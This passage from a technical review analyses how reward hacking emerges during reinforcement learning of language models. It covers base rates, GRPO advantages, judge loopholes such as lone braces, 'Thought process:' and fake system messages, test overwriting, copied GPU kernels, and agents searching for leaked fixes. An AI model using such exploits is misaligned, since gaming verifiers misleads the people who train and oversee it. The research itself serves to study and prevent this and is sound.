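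Failed attempts do not bring the policy any closer to a reward it has never earned. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) demonstrates this with a small task in which a model must press coloured buttons in the right order. When the right order was green-blue-red, the starting policy entered it in 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised the rate to 100% within eight updates. The researchers then changed the order to red-red-green. Groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero.

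The second code is no longer than the first. If the buttons came only in these three colours, a policy that pressed them at random would enter any given code once in 27 attempts on average, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include it. The language model searched less effectively than random guessing because it preferred certain sequences. GRPO keeps no record of failed combinations, so each new group can repeat the same wrong answers. The experiment does not show that GRPO would fail to learn red-red-green after a first success.

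### Which of several loopholes comes first

When a verifier has several loopholes, the policy may almost never try the one that the verifier accepts most readily. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure, the product of base rate and acceptance rate, predicts which exploit takes hold first. They used mathematics problems with integer answers, judged by language models, rather than code. Exposure should matter for code too, but nobody has repeated the experiment with unit tests.

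Each judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer. Some judges can be fooled by answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems. They measured base rates by drawing 4,000 rollouts from the starting policy. With 256 rollouts per training step,

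expected rewarded exploits per step = 256 × base rate × acceptance rate

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these 14 patterns on its own, and only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them. So Lyu and colleagues raised the base rates before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. They made three starting policies this way, rotating the doses so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Two runs with the same judge could then have the same acceptance rates but very different base rates.

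Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps each, three of them starting from a policy without any planted patterns. They defined onset as a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of test answers that used a pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. The rise had to last for two consecutive evaluations, ten steps apart.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and in each one the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the base rate multiplied by the acceptance rate. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in six runs, the highest base rate in two, and neither in five.

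These 12 runs came from just three fine-tuned starting policies, so they are less independent than they look, and the patterns together had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with six new starting policies. Each had only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that one pattern had the higher base rate and the other the higher acceptance rate. Two of these runs used the same judge:

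| Run | Pattern | Base rate | Acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step | Took hold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes, at step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure determined which pattern won in all six runs. In run A, the more frequent pattern won even though the judge accepted it less often, while in run B the less frequent one won because the judge accepted it three times as often.

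Acceptance rate alone still gives a good idea of which patterns are dangerous. In the main runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for acceptance rate and 84.7% for base rate. A developer who could measure only one factor would do better to test which patterns the judge accepts. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. R1-Distill-Verifier graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was developed from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older model. On hard problems with the same three starting policies, training exploited R1-Distill-Verifier every time and the older model only once.

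### The number of rewards before onset

In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, a pattern collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. If an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, the time to onset should be inversely proportional to exposure, and the measurements are close to this. Writing x for the expected rewards per step at the start, the fitted relationship is approximately

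onset step ≈ 280 / x^1.03

so halving the exposure about doubles the wait. In practice the number of rewards per step did not stay at x. The winning patterns collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate on average, because training was already making them more common.

No pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold in the main runs. This threshold depends on run length, because according to the fitted line, a pattern that started at half that rate would reach onset at about step 290, too late for a 300-step run to confirm it.

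The unseeded policy was much further from the threshold. Even if a judge had always accepted the patterns, the run would have started with fewer than 0.03 rewarded exploits per step. One unseeded run against a highly vulnerable judge produced five pattern responses among 76,800, and no unseeded run led to exploitation. Extending the fitted line to such low exposure gives an onset after more than 10,000 steps. This is only an indication of scale, because the line was fitted to much higher exposures, but it makes the absence of hacking within 300 steps unsurprising.

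Blocking one loophole gave little protection when another had similar exposure. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to reject one pattern, and all four still ended in exploitation. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had taken hold before, another took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the first had. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would take hold in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern was accepted 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's average answer, so its rewards did little to reinforce it and it stayed rare.

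Exposure at the start also does not predict what happens after the first takeover. In one of the two-pattern runs, the lone brace took hold at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50. By step 300, "Thought process:", which the judge accepted more often, had replaced the brace. Once most of a group consists of one exploit, another pattern gains only if it earns reward more often than that exploit does. A researcher who looks only at the final model may therefore misidentify which pattern training found first.

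Lyu and colleagues tested only one small policy, and exploitation occurred only on hard problems, so the count of several hundred rewards should not be assumed to hold in other training set-ups. Lyu and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 0.000001. Wong and colleagues used 0.00007, although they trained a small set of added weights, for which developers usually choose higher rates. In Wong's environment, 0.23 exploits per step led to a takeover within about 100 steps. At the same rate of exploits, Lyu's fitted line predicts onset at nearly 1,300 steps.

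### Rewarding a planted word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheaper way to study rarity. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, asked Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write short texts. It secretly rewarded the model for using a particular word, such as "silver". The reward was a weighted average:

reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

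The visible reward measures how well the text follows the instructions, and the hidden reward depends on whether the text contains the planted word. The weight w sets how much the word counts. This is a simplified reward hack, because the model does not have to understand or deceive a verifier. Its advantage is that the presence or absence of the word is indisputable. The hidden reward also accepts every occurrence, so exposure equals the base rate.

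The prompt for the rarity test was to write a story about an ancient forest, with no other requirements. Prime Intellect ran a separate 100-step experiment for each word, with a batch size of 128.

| Planted word | Base rate | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
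| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

If the batch size is the number of rollouts, "Tuesday" initially appeared about 0.2 times per step, close to the 0.23 in Wong's environment, and both took hold within roughly 100 steps. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks, models and definitions of onset differ.

As the base rate falls, the wait grows more slowly here than in the experiments on mathematics. The base rate of "Tuesday" is 50 times lower than that of "forgotten", while the wait is about ten times longer. Prime Intellect reports that above a base rate of 1%, each doubling of the rate shortens the wait by only three to five steps. The different definitions of onset may explain part of this. Lyu and colleagues defined it as a rise of five percentage points, whereas Prime Intellect defined it as the point when half of the stories contained the word. The second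 definition includes the time an established exploit takes to spread, which makes up most of the wait for common words.

The base rates of the rarest words are also uncertain. All six rates in the table are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on 640 stories. "Tuesday" would then have appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. A single occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%. The nearly identical results for "copper" and "ocean" are therefore weak evidence, and the rates in the lower half of the table are too uncertain to fit a precise curve.

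### The three phases of a takeover

Prime Intellect divides the rise of "silver" in its instruction-following task into three phases. In the first, the share of texts containing the word stays near zero and the hidden reward barely varies. In the second, the share climbs to about half within roughly 20 steps. The third phase, which Prime Intellect calls liftoff, begins when the share passes one half and stays above it. The variation in the reward then falls back towards zero as nearly every text contains the word.

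GRPO's advantage formula gives a similar pattern. If k of the 16 rollouts in a group contain a rewarded exploit and the others earn nothing, the exploits receive the following push:

| Exploits in the group | Advantage of each | Sum over all exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 6.93 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

As exploits become more common in a group, each one receives a smaller push, but their total push grows until they make up half of the group. Early on, the growing number of groups with at least one exploit matters more. Together, these two effects keep exploits rare for a long time and then make them spread quickly. The spread ends when no rollouts without the exploit remain to score lower than the rest.

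In every run that hacked, the variation in the hidden reward peaked within two steps of liftoff. Prime Intellect acknowledges that this follows almost automatically from the mathematics. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is h(1 − h), where h is the share of rollouts that earn it, which is largest when h is one half. The peak is therefore a poor early warning, because the exploit is already in about half of the outputs when it occurs. When the share is 5%, the variance is only about a fifth of its maximum.

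A rare exploit can also spread when training makes its usual context more common. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model had moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories with specific details, where a day of the week is less out of place. Rewarding "copper", which was almost as rare at the start, caused hardly any such change, because a copper key fits easily into a forest story. In coding, an exploit may similarly depend on a style of program or a line of reasoning that has to become common first.

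### Whether any exploit is too rare to be learned

Prime Intellect concludes that "there is no rarity floor for hacks" and that rarity affects only how fast a model learns them. Its experiments support a narrower claim, because every word tested was common enough for the model to sample it many times. If the batch size counts rollouts, a run has 12,800 of them, and a word with a base rate of 0.16% would appear about 20 times even if training had no effect. Testing the broader claim would require a much rarer word, such as one with a base rate of 0.001%, which would have about a 12% chance of appearing at all in a run.

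The button experiment and the unseeded mathematics runs cover the range that the planted words do not. When the code was red-red-green, the model never entered it and never improved. In the unseeded runs, the policy produced a few of the patterns, but their rate did not rise sharply. Neither result proves that a much longer run would also have failed.

An exploit with a nonzero probability may never be amplified, because real runs stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps and its probability can fall in the meantime. Prime Intellect argues that any output with a nonzero probability is already on its way to being amplified, which would be correct for a run of unlimited length in which the exploit's probability never fell. Lyu and colleagues found that the patterns they had planted became rarer during training unless the judge accepted them. Updates that favour honest solutions can also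 make an exploit rarer before the policy has sampled it, even if the verifier would accept it.

The rarest exploit a run is likely to find therefore depends on the run's size. An exploit will probably never appear if its base rate is far below one divided by the total number of rollouts, which is about 0.002% for Wong's runs. An exploit somewhat above that limit will probably appear, but the few rewards it earns may have no lasting effect. Making the run ten times longer lowers the limit by a factor of ten, so an exploit that was too rare to appear in a pilot run may appear in the full one.

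### Different outcomes from the same settings

Two runs with identical settings can end differently because they draw different rollouts and may see the problems in a different order. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B ten times on simple Python problems, changing only the random seed, which determines these choices. Each prompt showed one test and hid the rest. The model earned a reward of 1 for passing the visible test, minus a small penalty for long programs. Each step used eight rollouts per problem.

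After 120 steps, Jiang and colleagues tested each model on 60 new problems. They classed a model as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of problems. They classed it as hacking if its pass rate was more than 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on all tests. They called any other model "alive and honest".

| Result | Number of seeds | Passed the visible test | Passed all tests |
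|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90% to 100% | 1.7% |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Alive and honest | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

The last label is generous, since that model passed the visible test on five of the 60 problems and fully solved none. Jiang and colleagues note that the label does not guarantee honesty. None of the ten runs produced a model that was useful for programming, so the seed only determined whether the model learned to hack or failed altogether.

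A researcher who had run only one seed would have had a three-in-ten chance of seeing no hacking and might have concluded that the environment was safe. Even ten seeds give only a rough estimate, because seven hacking runs out of ten are compatible with a true hacking probability of anywhere from 35% to 93%. In a second set of ten runs, a monitor penalised suspected hacks. Seven of those models counted as honest, two hacked and one collapsed. The gap between the pass rates was 33 percentage points in one hacking model and 85 in the other.

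Some of this variation is probably unrelated to when the model first found the exploit. The collapsed runs lost the ability to pass even the visible test, which suggests that training was unstable. Jiang and colleagues do not report a base rate for this set-up, so we cannot calculate how much of the variation came from luck in sampling.

By a rough calculation, a run in Wong's environment samples an average of 4.6 exploits in its first 20 steps. By chance alone, about one run in 18 would sample at most one, and about one in ten would sample eight or more. These early differences can grow, because a policy that has learned to hack a little samples more hacks. When Wong and colleagues tested monitors meant to suppress the exploit, most runs either stayed free of hacking or rose to hacking rates of 40% to 60%, with few results in between.

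Luck matters much less when exploits are common. In Lyu's two-pattern runs, the winning pattern earned at least three rewards per step from the start, or more than 60 in 20 steps, and random variation in such a count is about 12%. Lyu and colleagues ran each of three set-ups with two seeds, and onset came at steps 60 and 50 in one set-up, 40 and 40 in another, and 60 and 50 in the third. When an exploit's base rate is one in a million, the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. If a developer repeated Wong's run 20 times with such an exploit, about one run would be expected to sample it, and a single reward might still have no detectable effect.

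## How honest solutions compete with exploits

When the verifier rewards an exploit, the size of the update depends on the other programs the policy wrote for the same prompt. Training doesn't reinforce the exploit at all if every honest program in the group also passes, and reinforces it as much as it can any single rollout if they all fail. A problem's difficulty therefore affects how strongly training reinforces an exploit, even when the exploit is equally easy to write on every problem.

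### The advantage as a function of group success

Let q be the share of a group that earns the reward, honestly or not. With rewards of 0 and 1, the group mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A rewarded rollout then has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

and an unrewarded one has −√(q/(1 − q)). For a group of 16 that contains one successful exploit, this gives:

| Honest programs that pass | q | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each failure |
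|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 8/16 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 11 | 12/16 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 14 | 15/16 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | no failures |

Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by 15 instead of 16 in a group of this size. That lowers 3.87 to 3.75 and 1.00 to 0.97.

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as accuracy rises during a run, the advantage of correct answers shrinks towards zero while the few remaining failures receive large negative advantages. An exploit that the verifier sometimes rejects does badly on easy problems because it is reinforced only slightly when it passes and penalized heavily when it fails.

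The two effects combine into one formula. If the verifier accepts an exploit with probability a, and the exploit is too rare to change q, its expected advantage is

a√((1 − q)/q) − (1 − a)√(q/(1 − q)) = (a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

An exploit's expected advantage is positive only if the verifier accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the group's average rollout. If the verifier accepts an exploit 61% of the time, the expected advantage is about +1.0 on a hard problem where 20% of rollouts earn reward, and −0.06 on an easy problem where 64% do. On the easy problem, training therefore slowly discourages the exploit even though it usually passes. An exploit that always passes has an expected advantage of 2.0 on the hard problem and 0.75 on the easy one.

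### The same patterns on hard and easy problems

Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of problem difficulty using the planted answer patterns and judges from their exposure experiments. They gave the untrained policy eight attempts at each of 21,845 mathematics problems. Problems it solved once or twice formed a hard set, and problems it solved five to seven times formed an easy set. The policy's accuracy was 16.6% on the hard set and 76.1% on the easy set. Combining four judges with three starting policies gave 12 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in their problems.

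In seven of the 12 pairs, a pattern took hold on the hard problems but none did on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. If difficulty made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time. Three of the other five pairs used a judge that accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, so there was almost nothing to exploit in those runs.

Exposure does not explain the difference. On the hard problems, patterns took hold from exposures as low as 1.92 expected rewards per step, while on the easy ones, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 did not become more frequent. No pattern on the hard problems needed more than 804 rewards to take hold, and a pattern earning a steady 9.4 per step would reach that total in about 86 of the 300 steps. The judges were also no stricter on the easy problems, since they accepted 14.7% of the pattern responses on each set.

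The hard and easy problem sets differed in how often the other responses earned reward. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all responses on the hard problems and 61% to 67% on the easy ones. The formula for a rewarded rollout gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard set and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy set.

A gap of about 2.6 times might only slow a takeover. The expected advantage, which also counts rejections, better explains why none happened. On the easy problems, the judges accepted most of the high-exposure patterns about as often as an average response, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Lyu and colleagues multiplied each pattern's base rate by its expected advantage, and the resulting score ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

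Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. An accepted exploit's advantage is then 1 − q, which would have been 0.77 to 0.81 on the hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on the easy ones, so most of the gap between them would remain.

The two sets of problems also came from different sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets from a single source, so difficulty may not explain the whole result. The result may also transfer poorly to code. An exploit that overwrites the tests passes nearly every time, so its acceptance rate is above almost any q. Easy problems should weaken the reinforcement of such an exploit, but they would not reverse it.

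### Why the first exploit may not last

The formula for the expected advantage explains why "Thought process:" replaced the lone brace in one of Lyu's two-pattern runs. The judge accepted the brace on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, but the policy at first wrote the brace nearly four times as often. Once braces filled most of a group, q was close to 0.69, and the expected advantages were roughly these:

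| Type of response | Chance of reward | Expected advantage at q = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| "Thought process:" | 86% | +0.4 |
| Lone brace | 69% | 0 |
| Honest attempt at a hard problem | 17% | −1.1 |

The brace was no longer gaining probability, but "Thought process:" still was. Honest attempts earned far less than the new average reward, so training reduced their probability more strongly than before.

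Six of Lyu's runs had a second takeover like this, and in each the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first winner. In three of these six runs, all with two planted patterns, the second takeover came 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. The later patterns in these three started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46, too low for any pattern to win first in the main runs.

A pattern that the judge accepts at a higher rate can replace the most common one only if the policy still produces it. In one run, the claim of authority became common first. The judge accepted the empty explanation at a higher rate, but the policy had stopped producing it, so the claim of authority remained the most common pattern until the end of the run.

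If the policy solves a problem honestly nine times in ten, honest code can displace an exploit that passes 61% of the time, but not one that always passes. On hard problems, honest code is unlikely to displace either. A developer who finds a model hacking and switches to easier problems may therefore see a less reliable exploit fade while one that always passes persists.

### A hidden reward on top of the task

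In Prime Intellect's experiments with the planted word "silver", the model started hacking fairly early on a trivially easy task. This seems to contradict the results on easy mathematics. The model had to write about the benefits of exercise under rules such as using no commas, writing only in lowercase and producing exactly five sentences. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same, and changed how the rules counted towards the visible reward.

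| Rule for the visible reward | Behaviour of the visible reward | Steps until half the texts earned the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking came earliest when the model could not earn the visible reward, somewhat later when it always earned the full visible reward, and latest when it could gradually earn more of it. Prime Intellect attributes this to the visible and hidden rewards competing for the limited information in each update. If the visible reward is the same for every text, only the hidden reward distinguishes one text from another.

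The contradiction comes from how the rewards are built. Lyu's judges give a reward of 1 to both an accepted exploit and a correct answer, so an exploit has no advantage in a group where everything passes. Prime Intellect adds the hidden reward to the visible one, so a text that completes the task and contains "silver" earns more than one that only completes the task. The exploit therefore still raises the reward when the model already completes the task perfectly.

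Under GRPO's normalisation, even a very small hidden reward can produce a large advantage. Suppose the hidden reward has a weight of 0.1, and all 16 texts in a group pass the visible task. Fifteen earn 0.9, and the one with "silver" earns 1.0. Because the standard deviation is also small, the advantage of the text with "silver" is again 3.87. It would be the same with a weight of 0.01, or if all 16 texts failed the visible task. But if the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, independently of the word, "silver" at a weight of 0.1 adds only about 0.7 to a text's advantage.

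*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in agents trained with an additional reward at each step. When every attempt in a group fails, the weight of the additional reward cancels out of the advantage, so even a seemingly negligible reward can control the update. A later paper, *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), notes that the *Dark Room* study prevented the resulting collapse by not dividing by the standard deviation or by discarding groups in which every attempt failed. A filter that discards only groups with equal total rewards would not help, because the additional reward makes the totals unequal.

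Coding rewards often include additional terms, such as for speed or brevity. The reward in the HACKTRACE experiment, where most runs learned to hack simple Python problems, included a small penalty for long programs. When every program in a group passes the visible test, their rewards differ only by length, and a program that hard-codes the expected answer can be very short. This may partly explain why simple problems gave so little protection against hacking, although Jiang and colleagues did not test it.

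Prime Intellect reports one run per setting and no error bars. Lyu's repeated runs differed by up to ten steps, so the gap between 51 and 58 steps could be due to chance. The two gradually improvable tasks also differ by 19 steps, more than the gap between either saturated task and the average over all checks. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing, but it comes from a single 1-billion-parameter model.

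Prime Intellect tried to block the hack by adding a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which "silver" does, but this made hacking easier. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the rule limited how far the visible reward could rise, and once that reward levelled off, training increased the hidden one instead. The rule was also a weak deterrent. If it counted as one of ten equally weighted checks, a text that broke it would lose at most a tenth of the visible reward, and a text that already contained "improve" would lose nothing more by adding "silver". A developer who forbids a coding construct to stop an exploit runs a similar risk if many honest programs need that construct and the penalty is only partial.

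### A GPU kernel that is only a copy

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. Each task supplies a working reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The model has to replace it with a faster version written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its processors. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores

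0.3 + reference running time / kernel running time

Baronio and colleagues first experimented with small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often hacked the reward. The 7B model did not learn the task. It copied the reference program or inherited its code. It also wrapped broken kernels in an error handler that ran the PyTorch version whenever the kernel failed, so a failed honest attempt still passed. They argue that the hacks were probably the only outputs with positive reward, so the normalisation reinforced them disproportionately.

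Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to QwQ-32B, a more capable model that could write some correct kernels from the start. It still cheated on tasks that required combining several operations into one kernel. It combined the simple operations and left the compute-intensive one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations and banned the constructs behind the earlier hacks. They give no hacking rates for the two models, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how much the stronger model helped.

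The scoring formula suggests why a stronger model was not enough. A copy of the PyTorch reference runs at the same speed as the reference and scores 1.3. Before training, QwQ-32B produced a correct kernel in 11% of its attempts on the evaluation tasks, with up to eight rounds of revision per attempt. Its average speed, counting failures as zero, was 0.08 times that of PyTorch. The successful attempts therefore averaged roughly 0.7 times PyTorch's speed and would score about 1.0. In a group with one copy, five such kernels and ten failures, the copy would have an advantage of 1.8 and each honest kernel 1.2. Correct honest kernels reduce the copy's advantage, but a kernel has to run faster than PyTorch to outscore the copy.

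### Whether harder problems also prompt more cheating

So far the exploit's base rate has stayed fixed while the difficulty changed. But a model may also try to cheat more often on hard problems, which would raise the base rate as honest solutions succeed less often.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, to eight coding models and to Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each model attempted each task three times. The agents could read the project but not change it. Gui had blocked the network and removed later versions from the project's history, so the agents could not access the published fix. Nearly every model still searched for it by looking for later versions, searching the version-control system's internal storage, or scanning the whole disk for another copy of the source. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such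 attempt, apart from package queries in a build task, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

Models searched for the answer most often on the hardest tasks. The only two tasks where no model did so were trivial ones, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label. Seven of the eight models searched when asked to change how LLVM, a compiler project, handles modules without debugging information, but only two did when asked to make the location of a formatting tool configurable.

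Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varies between attempts, so the "hardest" tasks are those at which a model succeeds about half the time. Developers would often choose to train on such tasks. The attempts to hack earned no reward in this test, and Gui believes that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it tested only finished models.

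*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied difficulty while keeping the same loopholes available. Five models played three puzzle games at five levels each. Harder levels allowed fewer guesses in Wordle, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more. Hacking rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. Each combination had only ten runs, but the controlled comparison makes it more plausible that difficulty itself prompts cheating.

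*SpecBench* (2026) measures hacking in large coding tasks as the gap between a program's score on the visible tests and its score on held-out ones. For the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The paper attributes the growth more to the number of parts that have to work together than to the difficulty of individual parts. The gap was smaller for more capable models. It also includes honest bugs that the visible tests miss, which are more common in large programs.

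A harder problem can also make an exploit harder to carry out. Khalifa and colleagues found lower hacking rates on LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, an easier set of short Python exercises. Overwriting the tests takes the same few lines on every problem, but an exploit that depends on understanding the problem may become rarer on harder problems, as honest solutions do.

### Training at moderate difficulty

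Prime Intellect recommends tasks of moderate difficulty to reduce hacking without changing the reward. The advantage formula supports this for exploits that replace honest work. When half the rollouts in a group of 16 succeed, a lone exploit among them gets about a quarter of the push it would get if every other rollout failed. The total push towards successful rollouts is also largest at a success rate of one half, so developers would have reason to choose such tasks even if no exploit existed.

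An exploit that always passes still has a positive advantage on moderately difficult problems, so moderate difficulty only delays the exploit. Gui's results also suggest that models that already tend to search for answers will do so most often on these problems.

Difficulty also changes as the policy learns. *PAPO* (2026) found that the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy levelled off during training. A developer who wants to keep the success rate near one half has to measure it again during the run and add harder problems. Honest solutions compete least with exploits on these problems, and Deng and colleagues found that ordering problems from easy to hard led to hacking earlier than many other orders did.

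Leaving out problems that the policy almost never solves removes the best opportunities for reinforcing an exploit. The larger drawback is that it also removes the rollouts from which the policy could learn to solve hard tasks, since GRPO gives a lone honest success the same advantage of 3.87 as a lone exploit. Easy problems do not replace those rollouts. When Baronio and colleagues trained a 14B model only on easy kernels, the reward soon stopped rising, and they went on to train QwQ-32B on a mixture of difficulties.

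Developers who need to train on hard problems can check the few programs that pass. Suppose 0.1% of rollouts on every problem are expected to contain a rewarded exploit. Exploits then make up about 0.5% of all passes on problems where honest programs pass 20% of the time, but 91% where honest programs pass 0.01% of the time. On problems that hard, 1,024 rollouts would contain about one pass on average, so a person or a slower, stricter verifier could check every pass before using it in an update.

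Researchers who want a model to learn an exploit can choose problems that the model rarely solves but where the exploit is no harder to write than on easier problems. Wong and colleagues met both conditions by using medium and hard LeetCode problems with an exploit that only required the model to define an empty function.

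## Exploits that take several steps, and what reward shaping does to the search

A model can overwrite a test function by adding two lines to a program, but other exploits require an agent to take several actions. To copy the official fix for a bug, for example, an agent has to find where the project stores the fix, read it, and apply it to the right file. The agent earns the reward for this exploit only if it completes all three actions, so the exploit is rarer than any one of them. Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate progress, which can make a long sequence much easier to find, whether it leads to an honest solution or an exploit.

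### One score for the whole run

An agent's rollout alternates between text the model writes and results its tools return. The verifier usually runs only once, at the end. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on a mixture of bug repair, feature development, terminal and office tasks. On the feature tasks, the stronger model averaged 77 actions per rollout early in training and about 514 tokens per action, or roughly 40,000 tokens per rollout. The verifier then returned 1 if every required test passed and 0 otherwise.

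Zhang and colleagues calculated a rollout's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts in its group from its own reward. They did not then divide by the standard deviation, which GRPO does. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −0.14. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so if three of the 77 actions were responsible for a success, the other 74 are reinforced just as strongly.

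This can work because useless actions appear in failed rollouts about as often as in successful ones, so over many groups the updates for and against them roughly cancel. An action's expected advantage is the success rate of the rollouts that contain it minus the average success rate. But the updates need many successes to cancel, and when an exploit has succeeded only once, training has also reinforced everything else the model did in that rollout.

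Training on the office tasks went wrong in a way that fits this account. The language model that graded these tasks penalised malformed tool calls too lightly. At step 93, one rollout earned the full reward even though the tool interface had rejected 90 of its calls in 144 turns. By step 95, every office rollout used for training contained rejected calls. Zhang and colleagues went back to an earlier version of the model and deducted 0.1 for each error, but the problem returned, and did so again after they shortened the rollouts. Training became stable only when the first malformed call ended the rollout with a reward of zero.

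### Three actions at 5% each

Suppose an exploit requires three actions, and the policy takes each one with a probability of 5% once it has taken those before it. The exploit's base rate is then

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%. With 256 rollouts per training step, the expected numbers are:

| Actions completed | Share of rollouts | Expected number per step |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 5% | 12.8 |
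| The first two | 0.25% | 0.64 |
| All three | 0.0125% | 0.03 |

The full exploit appears about once every 31 steps, whereas the policy would earn a partial reward for the first action about 13 times per step. A 200-step run would contain about six complete exploits. If the exploit needed a fourth action, also with a 5% probability, the chance of seeing it at all in such a run would be only 27%.

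With a reward only at the end, the first action gets little reinforcement on average, even when the policy takes it. Rollouts that begin with it succeed 0.25% of the time, compared with 0.0125% of all rollouts, so its expected advantage under the formula Zhang and colleagues use is about 0.0024. The third action, taken after the first two, has an expected advantage of almost 1, but the policy rarely reaches it.

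Measuring each action separately and multiplying the rates can badly underestimate how often an exploit occurs. Suppose an exploit takes three actions, and 1% of rollouts contain a plan to cheat. Each action has an 80% chance of occurring in those rollouts and a 4.2% chance in the others. Each action then occurs in about 5% of all rollouts, but all three occur together in 0.52%, which is about 40 times the product of the separate rates.

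Agents can also try again within the same rollout. If an agent has a 1% chance of searching for a stored solution at each of 77 actions, it will search at least once in 54% of rollouts. It is therefore safest to measure the share of complete rollouts in which the whole exploit succeeds.

### How exploits chain in benchmark runs

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, studied how agents combine weaknesses. They selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks, and three annotators reviewed each one. They found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%). The researchers selected the runs and included some in which people had deliberately elicited an exploit, so 69% is not a base rate. The runs also come from evaluations, so they cannot show how reinforcement learning would change the behaviour.

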